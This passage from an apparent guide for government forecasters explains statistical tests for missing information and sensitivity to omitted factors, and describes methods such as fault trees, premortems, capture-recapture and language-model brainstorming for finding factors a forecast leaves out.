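As in the earlier formula for judges, Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information, and U is the private information. An expert who notices U might still use it crudely, reacting only to whether it is good or bad news. A good algorithm that uses only X could then be more accurate than the expert, even without U.

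The test needs the recorded information, the expert's prediction and the outcome for many cases. It works as follows:

1. Pair cases whose recorded information is identical or nearly so.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Add up the errors across all the pairs, using the predictions as they now stand.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, perhaps 1,000, and count how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones.

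If the expert uses only the recorded information, plus some random variation, it shouldn't matter which of two cases with identical records gets which prediction. Predictions shuffled between such cases would then often do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the expert must be telling apart cases that look the same in the data. When J of K shuffled sets do at least as well as the real predictions, the p-value is about (J + 1)/(K + 1).

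Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs can make bleeding worse, and the hospital may have no record that the patient takes them.

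By ordinary accuracy, the doctors looked no better than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or came back after being sent home. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more patients who needed care.

The swaps gave a different picture:

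| Pairs of patients | Swaps that would add errors | Swaps that would remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

In each of these pairs, the two patients had the same values for all nine facts. Most swaps changed nothing, because the doctors had admitted both patients or because both had the same outcome. But in 44 of the 1,000 pairs, only one patient needed care and the doctors admitted only one. In 42 of those 44, they admitted the patient who needed care.

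Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm using only those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. This result holds however a hospital weighs a missed patient against a needless admission, because each swap that matters either adds one of each or removes one of each. The result is much weaker evidence about how useful the doctors' extra knowledge was, since that knowledge made a visible difference in only about 4% of pairs. It also doesn't identify the missing fact. Blood thinners are a plausible candidate, but the doctors may have been responding to something else.

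Part of the result could come from how the hospitals learned about outcomes. If doctors sent home a patient who later went to a hospital outside the system, the records might show no problem, and the doctors' decision would look better than it was. Alur and colleagues reduced a related problem by relying on the fact that a different specialist usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure.

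The test suits repeated local forecasts better than a single national forecast each quarter, which gives a ministry nothing to pair. If 300 housing offices each predict every month whether applications will exceed their capacity, the ministry could pair offices with similar data and swap their predictions. Pairing gets harder as the model uses more inputs, because fewer cases look alike. Accepting looser matches produces more pairs, but the paired offices' predictions may then differ because of recorded differences between the offices.

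If an AI forecaster reads hundreds of articles, the ministry could pair questions to which the system gave the same probability. Alur and colleagues note that this version tests only whether people add information to that system's forecasts. Another system might already have extracted that information from the same articles.

The test also assumes that people's predictions don't change the outcome. If an office predicts a surge and then finds homes for families before they apply, its correct warning will look like a mistake.

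### When the expert also acts

*Discretion in the Loop* shows what happens to the swapping test when that assumption fails. It adapted the test to the Georgia State University advising trial, where advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling. The researchers paired students with similar backgrounds, swapped the records of the help they had received, and checked whether the real pattern of help was more closely related to later grades or enrolment than the swapped patterns were.

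After correction for multiple tests, five of the 20 kinds of help had a significant relationship with what happened that term or the next. They made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the data, which is where the earlier estimate of two-thirds comes from. That figure counts every use of the five, including routine ones, so it doesn't show that advisers used outside knowledge two-thirds of the time. The five corrected p-values were also all at least 0.039, close to the usual limit of 0.05.

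Three of the five kinds of help were associated with worse outcomes. Advisers may have used their expertise to spot and focus on students with problems that the data didn't show, but the help could also have done harm. Recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled, perhaps because students who ask for a schedule already plan to return. *Discretion in the Loop* proves that data on actions and outcomes alone can't distinguish such explanations. So passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers chose their help expertly.

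The information used to pair students also makes the test easier to pass. The researchers didn't have the algorithm's past risk scores, so they paired students on what the university knew at enrollment. An adviser could therefore pass by looking at last term's grades, even though an algorithm could use those grades too.

The advisers' written notes are some of the best evidence in the study. One student had a medical condition that made walking long distances hard, so the adviser arranged classes in nearby rooms. A ministry that runs this test should keep such notes, partly because the test easily misses rare actions. If advisers give a kind of help to only three students, almost every pair contains two students who didn't receive it, so swapping them changes nothing.

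### Testing an estimate of a policy's effect

A forecast of a policy's effect needs different checks. Suppose about 400 districts report hospital admissions each summer, and some have opened cooling centres. The ministry estimates that the centres reduce admissions. An official points out that richer districts opened centres first and that richer people are healthier.

The ministry can check this with a negative control, an outcome that the suspected factor would affect but the policy could not. Cooling centres can't prevent winter flu, so the ministry repeats its analysis with flu admissions in place of summer admissions. If districts with centres also have fewer flu admissions, something else about those districts is probably making people healthier, and the estimate for the summer is suspect. The empty condition in the Freeciv test works the same way.

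Finding no difference in flu would make wealth a less likely explanation, provided the data could have revealed one. The test would not detect a factor that affects only summer admissions. If the same districts had also strengthened their power grids, the flu test would show no difference, but the estimated effect of the centres would still be too large. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) makes the same point about all checks of this kind, which can support a causal claim but not settle it.

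Their own method asks how strong an omitted factor would have to be to overturn the result. The ministry needs only two numbers from its analysis: the t-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. The calculation has two steps:

f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

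With t = 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f = 4/20 = 0.2. The robustness value is then ½ × (√(0.0016 + 0.16) − 0.04), or about 18%.

The variables in the analysis leave some variation unexplained, both in which districts opened centres and in how many people went to hospital. An omitted factor that explained 18% of the remaining variation in both, a correlation of about 0.43 with each, could reduce the estimated effect to zero. A factor that explained less than 18% of both could make the estimate much smaller but could not reduce it to zero. An omitted factor could also have hidden part of the benefit, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate.

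A weaker factor could still make the result statistically insignificant. By Cinelli and Hazlett's adjusted formula, a factor that explains about 10% of the remaining variation in both admissions and which districts opened centres would be enough. In their extreme case, where the omitted factor explains all the remaining variation in admissions, it would have to explain only about 4% of the remaining variation in which districts opened centres to eliminate the effect.

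A large data set can make a fragile result look secure. If the same t-value of 4 came from 40,000 degrees of freedom, f would be 0.02 and the robustness value only about 2%. More data reduces the role of chance, so even a tiny effect can be highly significant, but a weak omitted factor could still explain it. In *Long Story Short* (2021), which extends the method to machine learning, the estimate of how demand responds to price had robustness values of only about 1% to 2%. The paper considers it plausible that differences in people's true incomes could overturn the result.

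When whole districts adopt a policy, *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) uses group averages. A ministry would misjudge how much evidence it has if it treated 40,000 patients in 400 districts as 40,000 separate tests of a district policy.

### Judging whether such a factor exists

A robustness value of 18% is reassuring only if no missing factor is likely to be that strong. Planners usually judge this by using a factor they have measured as a benchmark. If average income explains 5% of the remaining variation in both centres and admissions, an unmeasured factor would have to be more than three times as strong as income to reach 18%.

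The comparison helps most when planners know how the policy reached people. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, in which people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. The attacks were largely indiscriminate within each village, except that attackers singled out women for sexual violence. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore suggest that gender was probably more closely related to being harmed than other personal characteristics were. The web page *sensitivity analysis* reruns the example and gives a robustness value of 13.9% for the effect and 7.6% for its statistical significance.

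Planners should treat the comparison as a rough guide. In *sensemakr*, a guide to free software for these calculations, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn that using a measured factor's figures without adjustment can seriously underestimate the possible bias, and they provide a corrected calculation. More fundamentally, *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) points out that there is no general reason to think measured factors reveal how much bias the unmeasured ones cause. Ministries tend to measure what is easy to measure. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) says these methods usually require a direct judgement about how large the bias could plausibly be.

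The calculation is still worth doing, because it replaces a vague objection with one that people can discuss. An official who says that "rich districts are different" now has to argue that wealth explains about 18% of the remaining variation. Planners will rarely find this calculation in published studies. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at 64 non-experimental papers with a clear causal strategy in three leading political science journals in 2017, and only four included a formal analysis of this kind.

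An AI system that predicts a policy's effect from what it has read has no t-value, so the ministry can't calculate a robustness value for its forecast. The ministry can calculate one for a study the forecast relies on, since most published regressions report the two numbers needed. If the forecast's main source has a robustness value of 2%, the ministry has a good reason to trust the forecast less.

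### Adding and withholding a fact

When the forecaster is a language model, the ministry can test the forecast it is about to use for a fact it suspects is missing. It runs the model many times on the same question, stating the fact in some runs and withholding it in others. A third set of runs includes an irrelevant statement about the same subject, since a mention alone may lead the model to give the subject more weight.

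For the bridge whose steel supplier has stopped deliveries, the results might be:

| Statement added to the question | Average chance of reopening on time |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| The steel supplier has changed its logo | 75% |
| The steel supplier has stopped deliveries | 52% |

The forecast falls by 28 points when the ministry states the fact and by 5 points in the runs about the logo, so the fairer estimate of the fact's effect is the difference, 23 points. If single runs typically vary by 10 points and each set has 20 runs, the standard error of a difference between sets is about 3 points. The 23-point effect is clearly more than chance, but the 5-point fall for the logo may not be.

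The ministry should save the articles from one search and use them in every run. Otherwise, searches in some of the runs without the statement might turn up the trade newsletter, which would shrink the difference between runs with and without the statement. The ministry should also word the statement neutrally, because "Crucially, the supplier has stopped deliveries" would also test the effect of the word "crucially".

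If the forecast hardly moves, the system may have ignored the fact or already taken it into account. More runs that state the opposite, that deliveries are on schedule, can help show which. If the forecast then rises sharply, the system had probably already allowed for a steel problem, and officials shouldn't lower its original forecast by hand.

Sarfati and colleagues came close to this test when they removed news articles from prompts one at a time. They also reran the unchanged prompts to control for random variation. But they averaged only three runs per prompt, so some of the changes they counted as large may have been due to chance.

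Their model readily accepts fabricated articles, which is a problem for the ministry's test. If the forecast falls when someone mentions the steel, that may show only that the model accepts whatever information it is given. The ministry itself has to confirm the fact about the steel and judge whether a drop of 23 points is reasonable.

Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for the extra runs. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article, the change in the written reasoning was only weakly related to the change in the forecast (a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Readings from a small program trained to read the model's internal activity matched the changes in the forecast more closely, with a correlation of 0.57 across both removed and fabricated articles. But a ministry would need access to the model's internals to use such a program, and companies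 that sell forecasts don't normally give customers that access.

The experiment had no irrelevant article as a control, so it can't separate the effect of a fact from the effect of mentioning something. The full procedure should count as unvalidated for now. Someone could validate it on questions whose answers are already known, by hiding a decisive fact from the system and checking whether adding it back makes the forecast more accurate. The model's training data would have to end before the events, or it might include the answers. Until that is done, the test is probably more useful for finding out whether a system has left out a fact than for deciding how far to move the forecast.

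### A factor that has never varied

None of these tests can measure the effect of a factor that has never varied in the data. The same is true of one that has always moved exactly in step with something the model includes. Suppose each extra degree of heat had always brought exactly half an hour of power cuts. The records would show 3.5 extra admissions per degree, and each of these explanations would fit them equally well:

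- heat adds 2 admissions per degree and power cuts add 3 per hour
- heat adds 3.5 and power cuts add none
- heat adds none and power cuts add 7 per hour

The ministry could not compare past errors, because days at the same temperature always had the same amount of power cuts. A manager who knew all about the grid could not have beaten the model, so neither the encompassing test nor the swaps would reveal that knowledge. For causal estimates, *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone cannot refute even the strong assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. An AI forecaster would still change its forecast if told that the grid was about to improve, but the ministry's records could not show whether the change was right.

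The ministry then needs evidence from a place where the factor varied, or it has to vary the factor itself. It could look at a region where the grid improved earlier, or ask the operator to strengthen the lines in some randomly chosen districts first. The finance ministry in the earlier example, whose past tax cuts had all been permanent, could study one-time rebates in other countries or pay one to a random sample of households before offering it to everyone.

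## Searching for factors nobody has named

A ministry can test whether a forecast omits a factor only after someone has named that factor. Often nobody does, partly because people who read a list of causes tend to assume it covers nearly everything. Psychologists first measured this tendency by asking people why cars fail to start.

### A car that won't start

Safety engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to break a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

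Other people saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The failures from those branches should have gone into "all other problems", but most of them didn't. The same researchers give the figures in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What "other" should have been |
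|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total share that people with the full tree gave to "other" and the three missing branches. The first group of students moved only about 16% of the missing failures into "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second experiment, people with a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less common overall.

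The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since they moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other", more than twice the share that students moved with the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

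Everyone had read in the instructions that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". So if a briefing says that demand for emergency housing depends on rents, unemployment and the weather, adding "this list is not exhaustive" probably won't help the reader much. The reader needs to see more of the missing causes.

### Why the list looks complete

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations. Readers may not think of the missing causes. The categories may be ambiguous, so that someone who sees no ignition branch counts an ignition fault as a battery problem. Or readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

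*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) adds a fourth explanation. It proposes that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. If n is the number of categories and w is the weight a person leaves on the equal share, then:

stated share = w/n + (1 − w) × believed share

If every category on a tree starts with an equal probability, "Other" gets 14% when there are seven categories and 25% when there are four, regardless of what the missing branches contain. In five studies, people's probabilities depended on how the researchers divided up the possibilities. The effect was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

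The simplest form of this explanation can't account for the whole car result. The students gave "other" 7.8% on the full tree, so w/7 was at most 0.078 and w at most about 0.55. The formula then predicts that "other" would get 0.468 − 4w/7 + w/4 on the first shortened tree, which is at least 29%. The students gave it 14%. Something else must have lowered the figure, and a likely reason is that the students forgot the missing causes.

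How a list divides up causes also matters when nothing is missing. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. A briefing with four lines about the weather and one about the courts could therefore make the weather seem more important than it is.

### Prompts from past failures

People mostly think of what has already happened to them. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people managing flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they should worry about. A group that starts from a blank page will probably do the same, so it helps to give them questions based on failures elsewhere. Slovic and colleagues list six things that experts tend to overlook, which make good prompts:

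- **People making mistakes.** Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room.
- **Gaps in current science.** Farmers and others used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects.
- **Parts that affect each other.** The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.
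- **Slow, cumulative effects.** Coal mining accidents were an obvious cost of coal power, but scientists took much longer to discover acid rain.
- **People reacting to protection.** Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on the flood plain, and average yearly losses can end up higher than before.
- **One cause that disables several safeguards.** At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

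For the housing forecast, the fifth prompt might lead someone to ask whether councils will send more families to the national scheme once they hear it has spare places. But people who have answered all six prompts could easily think they have finished, so it would be sensible to leave time afterwards for factors that fit none of them.

### Imagining that the forecast failed

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It works as follows:

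1. The leader tells the group that the plan has failed badly.
2. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of.
3. The group goes round the table, and each person reads out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all.
4. The group looks for ways to protect the plan against the most important ones.

For a forecast, the leader could say: "It is next March. We expected 40,000 applications for emergency housing and received 70,000. What happened?" A junior lawyer who knows about a pending court case can then mention it without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone for reasons. Having people write their answers separately also prevents the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else.

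The ministry should then repeat the exercise with a surprise in the other direction, such as only 20,000 applications. If it imagines only shortages, it will collect only reasons to think the forecast is too low, and could raise a good forecast.

*The premortem* explains that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein's widely repeated claim is that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the research showed only that they gave more reasons. The ministry gains nothing if a group comes up with 13 reasons instead of ten and the extra three are trivial.

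*The premortem* also calls the academic literature on the method thin. In one of the few direct tests, from 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but it could do harm if the plan or forecast was good.

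*Improving Planning* describes two further tests. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, using a premortem for half the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. In the second, 72 people assessed a plan for an engineering task. Those who did a premortem didn't produce significantly more reasons or solutions than those who imagined a worst case. A ministry that already works through worst cases may therefore find few additional factors by using a premortem.

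The method also seems to distract people from their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) found in experiments that it reduced overconfidence but led people to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. The team that built the housing model might name a recession and a cold winter but forget that its data leave out families staying with relatives. So the group should include some people who didn't build the model.

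A premortem takes perhaps an hour, and the cadet results are a fair reason to try one. But none of these tests showed that a premortem finds the decisive factor in a forecast more often than another method would.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Two separate lists can give a rough idea of how many factors neither contains. Suppose one team lists 20 factors and another lists 15, and ten appear on both. The first team found ten of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the factors there are, then its 20 are two-thirds of 30. In general:

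estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared factors = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different factors between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are missing. With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 3.4, so the true total could easily be 25 or 36.

Biologists developed the capture-recapture method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after inspectors have read a program or document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) says the method's purpose is to help decide whether an inspection can stop.

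The results in software are mixed:

- *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were much too low.
- El Emam and Laitenberger noted in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) that hardly anyone had evaluated the method with only two inspectors, the closest case to two teams with a list each.
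- *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used real requirements documents from a university course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped to show whether a document needed another inspection.

A ministry should therefore try to get at least four lists and use a version of the formula that handles more than two. It should use the result to help decide whether to keep looking, not as a count.

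### When the lists aren't independent

The estimate is too low when the teams tend to think of the same things. Suppose there are 40 factors. Twenty are well known, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other 20 are obscure, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each one. On average, each team lists 20 factors, and about 16.4 of them are on both lists. Together the teams find 23.6 factors and miss about 16, nearly all of them obscure. But the formula gives a total of 24.4, which suggests that they missed only about one.

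A factor that nobody could have thought of, like the reactions missing from the early ozone models, can't appear on any list, so the formula can't count it.

Separate teams can share a blind spot because they read similar news. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but both papers reported on accidents far more. The number of articles each paper ran on each cause of death had a correlation of 0.98 with the other's. Teams that relied on different papers would still have had nearly the same picture of what kills people.

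This problem gets worse when the teams use the same AI. In the extreme case, two teams submit the same 20 suggestions from a chatbot. The formula then estimates the total number of factors as 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, which implies that nothing is missing, however poor the list is.

The estimate can also be too high. If a ministry asks its lawyers for legal factors and its engineers for technical ones, their lists will barely overlap. With two shared factors instead of ten, the estimated total would be 150. Irrelevant suggestions also inflate the estimate. Suppose five of the factors that only the first team listed don't affect housing demand, and neither do the five that only the second team listed. Removing them leaves lists of 15 and ten factors, with ten shared. The estimated total is then 15, and the teams have already found all of them.

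A ministry often can't confirm that a factor is real, the way software inspectors can check a fault. Someone also has to decide whether "supply problems" on one list means the same thing as "the steel supplier stops deliveries" on the other. Counting eight matches instead of ten raises the estimated number of missing factors from five to about 10.5. The person who matches the lists should set the matching rules before calculating anything.

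### What a language model can add

A language model can suggest 200 possible factors in a minute or two. Apparently no one has published a test of how often such a list includes a decisive factor that a group of officials had missed, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In the hyperinflation tests by Merrill and colleagues, models that forecast prices far too high could usually identify the crisis when asked. Asking an AI forecaster separately what could end the trend takes very little effort and might reveal a factor the forecast left out. RAND's small pilot with virtual stakeholders is also encouraging, though it didn't compare the model's objections with those of real stakeholders.

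The evidence on variety is less encouraging. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch re-examined brainstorming experiments in which some people used ChatGPT. In one task, inventing a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people who had worked separately with ChatGPT all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Inventing a toy is very different from finding gaps in a forecast, and newer models may be more varied. But if nine departments asked one chatbot what a housing forecast had left out, they might well get similar answers. Giving each department a different chatbot may not help much, since models tend to make the same mistakes.

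A model's list may also favour dramatic causes, since models learn partly from news, but this is an untested guess. In the newspaper comparison, the causes of death that people overestimated were mostly dramatic, such as tornadoes and murder. A model could similarly list a cyberattack on the housing system before a change to a form.

If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each suggestion, a list of 200 takes 50 hours. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that a long, tidy list would make readers even more confident that nothing is missing. Even a long list will lack local knowledge that nobody has written down.

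A ministry could use its own records to measure how useful the suggestions are. It would take past forecasts that went wrong for a reason everyone now accepts, and choose a model whose training data end before the outcomes. For each forecast, it would ask the model and a group of staff who don't know the case to list 20 factors each. If the staff name the real reason in three cases out of 20 and the model names it in six, the model is worth using. The most useful figure would be how often the model names the reason when the staff don't.

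### People first, then the model

The order in which people and the model make their lists probably matters. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. People with different knowledge, such as front-line staff, lawyers and modellers, each write a list before they see anyone else's.
2. A language model writes its own list from the same description of the forecast, without seeing theirs. It should preferably be a different model from the one that made the forecast.
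3. An analyst merges the lists and uses the overlap to judge whether to keep looking.
4. The model sees the merged list and suggests what is still missing.
5. The people look at the model's suggestions and add anything these bring to mind.

Nobody seems to have tested this sequence against one that starts with the model. The argument for it rests on the fault-tree experiments, in which people who saw a partial list largely overlooked what it left out, and on the brainstorming results, in which people who started from the same chatbot ended up with similar ideas. If the lawyers begin with a chatbot's list of rents, unemployment and weather, they may never think of the court case.

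The last step matters because a list can also jog people's memories. "Changes in the law" is too vague to be useful as a factor, but a housing officer who reads it might remember the case. If people saw the model's list only at the start, they would get this benefit but might think less widely for themselves.

The full sequence would take too long for a forecast that a ministry updates every month. For those updates, asking only the model is better than not looking for missing factors, and the ministry could repeat the full sequence once a year or when something important changes.

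### Cutting the list down

Finding more factors doesn't help if nobody acts on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, making computer games over a year. In their premortems, the teams named an average of 17.8 reasons why their project might fail. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, but few teams then simplified their designs.

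The quickest way to shorten a list is to assume that each factor is real and ask whether the ministry would then do something different. Suppose the ministry will open an extra reception centre if it expects more than 50,000 applications, and the forecast is 40,000:

| Factor | Already in the forecast? | Applications if it happens | Would the ministry open the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling makes more families eligible | No | 55,000 | Yes |
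| A large landlord goes bankrupt | No | 52,000 | Yes |
| Unemployment rises as economists expect | Yes | 40,000 | No |
| The application form gets shorter | No | 41,000 | No |
| A charity opens a shelter | No | 37,000 | No |

Only the first two need more work. Nobody has to estimate how likely the others are, which saves most of the effort. Estimates of each factor's effect can be rough at this stage, so a factor that comes close to the threshold should stay on the list.

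This shortcut can miss factors that matter only together. Three factors that each add 4,000 applications wouldn't change the decision individually, but together they would bring the total to 52,000. If they have a common cause, such as a recession, the analyst should list the recession as one factor and add up its effects.

For each remaining factor, the ministry needs to know how likely it is and whether it can find out the outcome before it has to decide. Suppose the court has a 40% chance of ruling for the families. That raises the average forecast to 46,000, which is still below the threshold. But if the ruling is due in September and the ministry can wait until October to open the centre, waiting may be the best choice.

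The cost of checking matters too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the landlord will go bankrupt, which would delay the centre's opening at an extra cost of £3 million. Knowing in advance whether it will is worth at most 5% of £3 million, or £150,000. A few phone calls to people who know the company's finances are clearly worthwhile, but a £200,000 study of the rental market isn't, unless it would help with other decisions.

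If past data cover a surviving factor, the analyst can test whether the forecast leaves it out. Otherwise, the ministry can assign someone to watch for it and agree beforehand what they should report, such as a date for the court hearing or a missed payment by the landlord. The person who can open the centre should help choose those signs, because the game developers' experience suggests that people can name a problem and still leave the plan unchanged.

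## Choosing a plan when something may still be missing

A ministry that runs a premortem and compares several independent lists may still miss the factor that matters most, and it has to choose a plan anyway. If officials could estimate the probability that something important is missing, they could weigh it like any other risk. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a probability makes sense, because nobody can describe the missing factor.

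### A probability for "something else"

The simplest approach is to give some probability to a catch-all, the category "something not on this list". The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the idea in 1970. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that his catch-all covers everything except the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed so far. Shimony also wanted each newly proposed hypothesis to start with a high enough probability that evidence could eventually lead people to accept it. So if a housing officer suggests that a court case could raise demand, the ministry shouldn't start by giving that hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance.

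The main objection to the catch-all is that it may not mean anything to the person using it. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that to understand "every other way the world might be", people would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those they can't conceive of. De Canson defends the catch-all in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On her view, becoming aware of something means learning to tell apart possibilities that one previously lumped together. An official who hears about the court case would then split "something else" into "the court case" and "something else again".

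Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest version, which covers only what a person suspects they have left out. They compare it to driving to work instead of cycling because "some unusual road incident" might happen. The commuter can make that choice without a list of possible incidents. This version seems sufficient for policy, since a ministry cares only about omissions that would affect its plan.

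The probability of a catch-all such as "the model has left something out" is hard to update because a catch-all makes no predictions. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that the housing model has a serious omission. Applications then run far above the forecast, which would happen only 1% of the time if the model had no serious omission. To update the 10%, the official also has to know how often this would happen if there were one, and can only guess. A guess of 20% raises the chance of an omission to 69%, but a guess of 2% raises it to only 18%.

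### Learning from past surprises

Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. The philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue in 2006 that today's theories probably have serious rivals that scientists haven't conceived of. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) describes his main cases, three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin, for example, assumed that parents' features directly produce similar features in their children. He didn't consider that both might come from a common cause, the genetic material.

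Two other philosophers, Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, objected that these cases show the limits of individual scientists. A larger scientific community with more time did find what Darwin missed. Stanford replied that the number of possible theories seems unlimited, so we can't expect even a large community to consider them all.

Ruhmkorff thinks the evidence doesn't support that reply, because Stanford's sample is biased. It consists of theories that scientists have since replaced, each of which was bound to have had a serious rival. Current theories can't go into the sample, because nobody can confirm that they have no unknown rivals. He compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to record a place that has none. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, take a middle position and argue that the strength of Stanford's argument varies.

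Other philosophers want to see an alternative before they doubt a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Philip Kitcher: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". This rule is reasonable for scientists, who can keep using a theory until a better one appears, but it would serve a housing ministry poorly, because the ministry has to settle its plan before winter and might learn what was missing only when families had nowhere to sleep.

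Stanford's argument also concerns whether fundamental theories are true, and a forecast can be accurate enough to use even if the theory behind it is false. So a ministry can't learn from his cases how often a forecast fails badly enough to ruin a plan.

### When someone names a new possibility

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) propose in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative chances of the old ones should stay the same. In the earlier example of a government contract, adding a 20% chance that the government cancels the tender lowers every firm's chance by a fifth, so Firm A stays ahead of Firm B by the same ratio. The 20% itself has to come from somewhere other than the rule.

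Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. In one example, you see your partner entering your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, though you have seen nothing new. Likewise, if an official realises that the winner of the contract will have to pass a security check, and already knows that Firm A is foreign-owned, A's chances should fall relative to B's.

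A defender of the rule could say that the official first adds the security check to the list without changing the ratios, then revises the ratios in light of A's ownership. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial because nothing prompts it. They keep the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old comparison.

On their account, awareness grows in two ways. A person may discover a new possibility that rules out every listed one, such as the cancelled tender, or may split a listed possibility into finer ones, such as Firm A winning with or without its current staff. People often can't predict what they will discover, but they can expect to discover something, especially in new or complex situations like ones that have surprised them before.

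Steele and Stefánsson also propose that people who expect their awareness to grow should set their current probability to the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose an official sees a 10% chance that the housing model has a serious omission, but thinks she is equally likely to put it at 5% or 35% after an autumn review. The average is 20%, so that should be her estimate now. If she stays at 10%, someone could offer her a series of bets that each seem fair to her but together guarantee a loss.

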